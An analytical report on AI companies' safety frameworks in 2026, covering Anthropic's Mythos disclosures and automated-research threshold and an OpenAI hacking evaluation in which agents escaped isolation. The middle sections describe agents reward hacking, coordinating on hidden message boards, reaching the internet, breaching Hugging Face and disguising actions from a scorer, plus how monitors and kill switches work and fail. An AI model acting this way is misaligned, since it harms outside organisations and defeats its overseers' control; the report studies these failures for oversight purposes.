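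Anthropic judged that these errors weren't a significant danger with this model, but that the same standard of care "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It adds in the system card that it isn't confident it has found every such problem. Few companies publish this much about their own mistakes. But Anthropic was relying more on its own judgement while finding faults in the evidence behind that judgement.

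### The complaint about the risk discussion

Anthropic's policy also had rules about publishing, and some readers think the company broke them. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a LessWrong post, concerns two rules in the February version. If Anthropic publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the risks. It also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

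Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, the day of the announcement and 42 days after internal use began. According to the post, Anthropic probably broke the first rule. Anthropic quotes this rule in the system card to explain why it published the discussion, which suggests it considered the release to Glasswing's members a public deployment. But some of those members had been using the model for weeks. It is hard to see why giving it to 40 more organisations would be a public deployment if giving it to the makers of the world's most widely used software was not.

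A commenter replied that "public" most naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model, and suggested that Anthropic may have copied the paragraph from an older system card. Other parts of the card support this defence, including a footnote where Anthropic writes that the model "has not been released". If the commenter is right, the first rule didn't apply, and Anthropic published the discussion voluntarily.

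The case under the second rule is weaker. Anthropic found that the risk of the model acting against its developer's wishes was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers could disagree about whether that is a significant extra risk. The 30 days also start only when the company makes its determination, and the policy set no deadline for that. The post points out that Anthropic could therefore delay publishing by delaying its decision.

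The author doubts that the details matter much in themselves, but thinks a company that can't follow a simple checklist will do worse with harder decisions. Another commenter was tired of what they saw as a habit of implying a promise and then interpreting it more narrowly. The discussion contains no reply from Anthropic. In May, Anthropic announced that it had refined its approach to risk updates between regular reports, but didn't mention the complaint.

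Wording this loose makes a breach hard to prove. Careful readers couldn't agree on whether the rule had applied, which is the more useful finding. The delay may have done some practical harm, because Anthropic didn't publicly warn about the model's occasional reckless actions until weeks after the first partners had started using it. However, Anthropic may have warned them privately, and it reports no serious incidents from this early use.

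### Who deserves the credit for holding the model back?

thezvi found it alarming that the policy hadn't picked up the danger, and somewhat reassuring that Anthropic had held the model back anyway. On this view, a company that can be trusted will do the sensible thing without a rule, and a rule won't save anyone from a company that can't.

People who think the system worked have a reasonable case. Anthropic had kept testing for hacking although no threshold required it to, and it acted on the results. Five days before the announcement, it had revised its policy to say more clearly that it could pause development or take other precautions whenever it saw fit. A policy like this sets a minimum, and the people applying it are supposed to do more when they see a reason. Anthropic avoided the mistake of Columbia's managers, who stuck to their procedures when they should have investigated further.

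But this was a relatively easy test of Anthropic's judgement. Hacking was a familiar danger with established benchmarks, and the company had a team working on it. The evidence was also unusually clear, since the model could produce working attacks on real software. The 24-hour review is a better guide to how Anthropic handles something it doesn't expect, and that review missed the most serious behaviour.

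The lack of a threshold mattered even though the outcome was good. Without one, Anthropic hadn't committed itself to any standard for who could use the model, how closely it would monitor them, or what would have to change before a wider release. It could have lifted the restrictions a month later without breaking its policy, and outsiders would have had no promise to hold it to. OpenAI's staff at least had a written Critical level to point to when they became worried about Astra four months later.

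A hacking threshold written in February might have been bad, especially if Anthropic had based it on benchmarks that Mythos Preview was about to saturate. It could still have been useful if it had described a broad ability, such as completing an attack on a company's network without help, and required Anthropic to explain publicly how it would protect a model with that ability. Without a threshold, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic making the same choice again when the evidence was less clear or a competitor was about to release an equally capable model.

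## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Anthropic decided who should use Mythos Preview before the model had done any serious damage. But in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release the research model.

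In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can. It relied on isolation for safety. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for tampering with its surroundings to finish a task, and that such attempts became more common as training went on.

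### What the agents did

The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service, and then a way to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

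The attack began on 11 July. The agents exploited unreported flaws and used login details that people had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

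OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, and says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a shortcut to the flags, but they expected the scorer to reject any flag they hadn't obtained properly. They attacked Hugging Face to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't perform.

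Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized" and that the goal was still to find the solution. Others refused to take part, but this didn't stop the attack because the remaining agents could carry on.

METR's figures are the best independent evidence, but the investigation was short. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report mentions any removals that were important to their conclusions.

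A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. The Columbia board's report shows why this matters, because that board could establish who had dismissed the engineers' requests. OpenAI's own handling of the warnings was outside METR's remit, so the account of who noticed what comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

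### Who noticed first

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet during training | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
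| 5 July | After heavy agent activity crashed the internal service, staff found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
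| 19 July | An alert led staff to agents inside OpenAI's research network | Began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face, and announced it publicly on 21 July |

Hugging Face detected the break-in first. According to the broadcaster KQED, it wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been predicting. OpenAI didn't realise that the agents were its own until four days later, nine days after the attack began. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and sent Hugging Face a list to cancel. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on that list.

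OpenAI's staff had noticed the underlying behaviour about six weeks before the attack, so this was a failure to act on warnings more than to detect them. The 27 June alert was probably easy to dismiss because it came from a hacking test, where staff would expect hacking. On 5 July the responders treated the problem as an ordinary security fault. They closed the route the agents had used, told the software's maker about the flaw and carried on. Within about a day of the restart, the agents had found another way out.

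The Stanford research would predict this. The responders had an established category for security faults and applied it to something that was also a problem with the models' behaviour. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The incident also resembles Turner's account of disasters, since one team knew about the message board but the people in charge of the response didn't understand its importance.

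The delay may have made the models worse. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet, so the model could have learned from both.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that they "should have", which is more convincing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to such an incident.

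### What the framework required during a test

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models rated High, but requires them during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI didn't plan to release the research model and hadn't rated it Critical, so neither rule required safeguards during testing.

OpenAI's separate framework for its legal duties comes closer to covering this incident. OpenAI says it applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight, which the agents did. But the framework refers to deployment, and it isn't obvious that a model being tested counts as deployed.

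One could also reasonably argue that the research model should have counted as Critical. One of the two conditions for that level concerns new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, and OpenAI writes in its technical report that the incident showed agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". But OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, not to this model.

OpenAI could reply that the threshold describes what one model can do, whereas in July hundreds of agents pooled their work and relied partly on passwords that other people had exposed. Even if the stricter reading is right, it wouldn't have helped in time. A Critical rating would have required safeguards during the test, but OpenAI needed the test to find out whether the model was Critical.

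### The pauses in training

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of its research systems' access to the internet. It also paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

OpenAI announced a broader pause on 18 August. For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any of its AI development over safety. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

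It is hard to tell how much of this resulted from the framework. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited its finding about Astra. But OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused training after the incident to secure its systems. The first stops didn't depend on Astra's rating, because they came in July, before OpenAI's notice about Astra. The accident forced those stops, which none of OpenAI's thresholds had required.

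### The new monitoring

Before July, OpenAI used other models to monitor its models' chains of thought in many training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. It considered these the riskiest uses. The monitors didn't run on the ExploitGym tests.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors that need little compute run all the time, checking the model's internal activity at each token for suspicious patterns. If they find one, reviewer models examine the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Automated investigators, which need more compute, can then read the whole record and decide whether to call a person.

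OpenAI tested the system by replaying the July records through it. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An alert that early would have given the team plenty of time to stop them.

However, OpenAI ran the replay itself, with the benefit of hindsight. When it reviewed its old training records, it tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the monitors in the replay had the same tuning, their success on the July records is little evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. Judging by the interval, OpenAI also seems to have counted from the night of 9 July, although its own timeline shows agents reaching the internet early on 8 July.

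An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On-call staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity unless they can quickly prove the alarm false. This addresses the mistake better than faster detection would.

The monitors also need accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale, while trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read, but METR's finding is a reason to deny agents access to those logs.

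### The September incident

A real incident soon tested the new system. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

This is much better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would need to catch. But it is only one incident, and it resembled the July escape. OpenAI can also measure its speed only on incidents it detects.

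Stopping the run took much longer than finding the problem. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The agents in July spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, so a two-and-a-half-hour delay could matter in a faster attack.

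OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese technology site ITHome. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

| | July incident | September incident |
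|---|---|---|
| What the models were doing | A hacking evaluation | Training |
| How far they got | Into Hugging Face and OpenAI's research network | Limited internet access and an outside chatbot |
| Time until OpenAI understood what was happening | 12 days from the first internet access on 8 July | Less than a day |
| Pause afterwards | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | 11 days for the most capable models |

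To shorten the last step, OpenAI built a central switch, described in its *Control Room*. Every research job needs the switch's permission before a model can produce more output, and OpenAI says it can stop a job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch doesn't depend on the job obeying a shutdown instruction. But the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide, which was part of the problem in September. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or said how often false alarms have stopped work.

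OpenAI has continued to look for weaknesses in its isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack the barriers around its training systems. OpenAI reports escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been separate. It is much better for OpenAI to discover these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise, but they are a reason to doubt that any one barrier will hold.

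### Accidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Claude models had escaped from testing and breached three companies. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, Meta said a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system, and blamed a mistake by an independent testing company.

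These incidents make it harder to treat the July incident as a freak result of one very persistent model. OpenAI's agents got out in July by discovering new flaws, but in Meta's case and in OpenAI's September incident, somebody had configured the barriers wrongly, so a model didn't need exceptional ability to get out.

The Meta incident also points to a risk of outside testing. Independent testers can find dangers that a company has missed, but each tester needs an environment secure enough to contain the model. If a framework commits a company to more external testing without setting a standard for those environments, the testing could increase the risk it is meant to measure.

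### When testing causes the harm

Safety frameworks mostly treat an evaluation as a measurement that informs a later decision about safeguards. In July, the harm occurred before there was an evaluation result.

The conditions that make a test informative also make it risky. To avoid underestimating a model, evaluators remove its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time. Running many copies increases the risk. If 10,000 agents, isolated from one another, each had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

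A developer can't solve this by testing less, since customers might then be the first to discover what a model can do. But it can use safeguards that don't distort the test results. A filter that blocks hacking would lower a model's score on a hacking test, but monitoring and stronger isolation wouldn't. OpenAI could have had both in July without learning any less about the models.

*When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) quotes Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who argues that OpenAI also assessed the risk too early. He says the company relied on a judgement it made at the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks as it goes on. Each time an agent gains a new tool or ability, somebody should reconsider whether the task should continue. With tens of thousands of agents, most of these reviews would have to be automated.

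OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely, or ask for help, when a task is broken. Better test design can't fully remove this problem. Developers could drop tasks they know to be impossible, but a test will soon be saturated unless it includes some that no current model can solve. Those tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for a way out.

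## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

OpenAI's agents caused damage before the test had produced a result. Anthropic has had a different problem with its threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. The evidence of a change arrives months after the change happens.

This threshold matters for all the others because automated research could help models reach them sooner. In the earlier calculation, a developer whose models doubled in ability every four months had eight months to run its next test and build safeguards. If automated research doubled the pace, the developer would have four. Anthropic warns in its policy that faster AI research could make every other threat on its list "develop very quickly".

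### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic limits its assessments to AI research for now. It thinks progress is easier to measure in that field and that models are probably strongest there.

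Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if it sees a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automation. For this, several things must be true:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the usual rate.
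- The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

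A company that waited until its models could replace everyone would probably act too late, so a rule that applies while people still direct the work makes sense. But testing a single model can't show whether the rate of progress has doubled. Evaluators have to compare the trend across several models with the trend that would have occurred without AI's help, and nobody can observe that second trend.

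### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that rate fits two such years of progress into one, so the increase is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must supply the other factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). At these growth rates, a company would have to triple the pace of its algorithmic research to double its overall progress.

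Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers probably wouldn't be enough to reach the threshold. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, and they still have to wait for experiments to run, however quickly they can write the code. If the pace of algorithmic progress rose with the square root of research effort, doubling the effort would increase the pace by only 41%, and tripling the pace would take nine times the effort. The square root is only an illustration, but it shows how staff could honestly report large gains from AI while their company remained below the threshold.

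### How Anthropic ruled the threshold out

In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and found this increasingly hard to rule out. By April, it was asking whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one, which shifted the assessment from a particular model's abilities to the pace of progress across the company.

Anthropic argued in its February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The argument relied largely on unpublished evidence, including a staff survey that METR thought showed very little. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

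Staff surveys are quick and draw on people who know the work, but their results are hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what this would mean if it were literally true. On one interpretation, AI help would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

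Counting output doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produced per day, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Controlled trials would be better evidence but have become harder to run. METR (2026) explains that many developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once, so the time each task takes is a poor measure of how much the developer gets done.

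To assess Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic used task-based tests, another staff survey, examples of the model's work falling short of its researchers' work, and the trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic estimated the speed-up in that trend at 1.86 to 4.3 times, a range mostly above two, but it attributed the gains to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D" and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

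That may well have been right. METR later also thought that other causes had contributed heavily to the acceleration of late 2025. But the finding now depended on a judgement about causes, which is harder to check than a growth rate. It becomes even harder to check when AI helps with nearly all of the company's research, because little or no unassisted research is left for comparison.

### The August report in public and in private

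Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had saturated the best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

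*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a later passage in which Anthropic was still fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but now also believed that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". This complicates the argument from April, because if the models did help sustain the faster pace, Anthropic could no longer dismiss it by pointing to how it had started.

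Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

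METR reasonably suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". The public statement was true, but most readers would have assumed the figure was well below two. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and considers it "plausible that [Anthropic] had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

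The rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 would have made this doubt a reason to act. It required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and an estimate of 1.97 against a limit of 2 could hardly have met that standard. Under the 2026 wording, Anthropic has to determine that it has met the threshold, so the threshold remained formally unmet in August because the company was unsure.

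### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's wider investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

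The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same index behind Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

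Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

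Staff surveys gave a much higher figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The baselines also differ, since staff compared themselves with having no AI, while the index measures this year against earlier years in which they already had some.

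The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at open-ended work. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. This matters because Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress the company made without significant AI help. If an earlier period had been 20% faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

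METR's estimate of how much AI contributed creates a similar difficulty. Suppose Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the company would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace. AI has therefore multiplied its pace by only about 1.6, short of the doubling the policy requires. On this reading, Anthropic would need to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to meet the threshold, which is still within the range METR considered possible.

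Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. Cotra wrote in November with data up to October, so her view doesn't contradict the researchers who doubted that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July.

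### What METR could not publish

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on what was removed, but readers have to trust METR's judgement much more than METR would like.

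Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

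The second reason is a good one, because competitors could learn which methods work from detailed evidence that AI is speeding up research, and copy them. But withholding that evidence also protects Anthropic's business, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction served safety. A reviewer with no stake in the company could judge that, as long as the company couldn't edit the verdict. METR did manage to publish an unwelcome verdict. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

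### Why the evidence comes late

A benchmark score is a lagging indicator of faster research, because researchers must find an improvement, train a model with it and test the model before the score can rise. By then, research has already been faster for months.

One high score is also not enough to tell a single jump from a faster trend. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year on an index, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend line. Later models might go back to gaining 10 points a year, or they might start gaining 20. After six months, the two paths would be only 5 points apart, and each score has a margin of error.

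Anthropic faced roughly this question after Mythos Preview. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress stepped up once and otherwise continued at the same rate. The case for a faster trend depends heavily on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that the public hadn't seen. People outside the company therefore have older evidence than people inside it.

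Averaging adds more delay. If a company spends six months at its old pace and then six months at 2.5 times that pace, its average for the year is 1.75 times the old pace. It would still appear below the threshold half a year after passing it.

Leading indicators, such as how much of the research AI is doing or how productive staff feel, change sooner, but as the surveys show, nobody has a reliable way to convert them into a rate of progress. Anthropic has to choose between fairly clear but old evidence and recent evidence that is hard to interpret.

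Reviewing the evidence also takes time. The August report described the models Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published its review 113 days after that date. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

### The determination in the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had to file a prospectus describing the risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on accelerating research.

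| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated acceleration | Had Anthropic met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | System card for Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3 | No, because other factors explained the gains |
| 14 August | Public Risk Report | Less than 2 | No |
| August | Private Risk Report | Just below 2, or 1.97 as METR calculated it | No, though exceeding 2 was "plausible" |
| 26 October | Prospectus | None quoted | No current model designated as exceeding it |
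| 2 November | Prospectus, first amendment | None quoted | Not yet, but it "may imminently" do so |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9 | METR left the determination to Anthropic |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | None quoted | Not by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Prospectus, second amendment | None quoted | Yes, based on expectations |

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. This admission is valuable because it shows that this weakness of the threshold has already occurred in practice at the company.

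On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The company was relying on its overall pace and on "what we expect from future models", not on anything its current models had shown. It was still assessing the data and working out the implications. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 5 November McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, but the determination first appeared in a document for investors.

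The prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 card are consistent. The card covers one model, which Anthropic thought was not close to replacing its research staff. A rate of progress is a property of the company's whole series of models, so no single model can meet that part of the threshold. The usual practice of assessing one model at a time, with a system card for each release, is therefore a poor fit for this danger, though it suits dangers that belong to a particular model.

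### What meeting the threshold requires

Nothing in the list of measures attached to this threshold requires Anthropic to stop or slow its research. The company instead plans to:

- carry out ambitious "moonshot" projects to protect its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models
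- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
- make its own attempts to break its safeguards more effective than those of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding ways around them
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one independent external reviewer

Anthropic had finished some of this work beforehand. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its goal for breaking its own safeguards on 6 October, almost three months ahead of schedule. It built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards and compared the results with those of the bug bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Anthropic had the same advantage with Opus 4, when it started building safeguards before it needed them.

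Anthropic also recommends much stricter measures for every developer at this level. A developer should make a strong argument that neither top state-backed attackers nor its own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that they manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

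Anthropic's duty to get an external review may have a gap. The company must arrange a full review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that it has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects of future models, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that this duty hasn't started. Anthropic separately plans to get external review at the threshold, so a reasonable reader would still expect one. But it would be better for the duty to start whenever Anthropic determines that it has met the threshold.

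The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review at any time. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. Formal reviewers under the policy would have more freedom than METR had. They would see a report with only legally necessary redactions, and they could publish any criticism that didn't disclose confidential information.

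### Forecasts as triggers

The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before benchmark scores confirm that the threshold has been met, which is sensible because those scores lag behind the progress they measure. If it takes six months to confirm that the rate of progress has doubled, models will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace by then. Security projects and monitoring systems also take a long time to build, so even a rough forecast could be more useful than an accurate measurement that comes too late.

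Forecasts don't always give early warning, though. thezvi points out that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If Anthropic had relied on those forecasts, it would have taken longer to conclude that it had met the threshold than it did by looking at its own data.

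Forecasts are also much harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine the data behind the 1.97 figure and question what it meant. The prospectus doesn't identify the future models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things the redactions prevented it from discussing. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging whether Anthropic declared the threshold met too early or too late.

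Neither "expect" nor "cannot be ruled out" specifies a probability. But when a company decides whether it can rule out a model having reached a threshold, test scores limit what it can plausibly claim, whereas there may be no agreed score for a forecast.

Anthropic's incentives in November were mixed. A company can be sued for leaving an important risk out of a prospectus, which is a reason to disclose the threshold early. Investors might also welcome the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up. Neither motive shows that the determination was wrong, and both could disappear once the shares are on sale.

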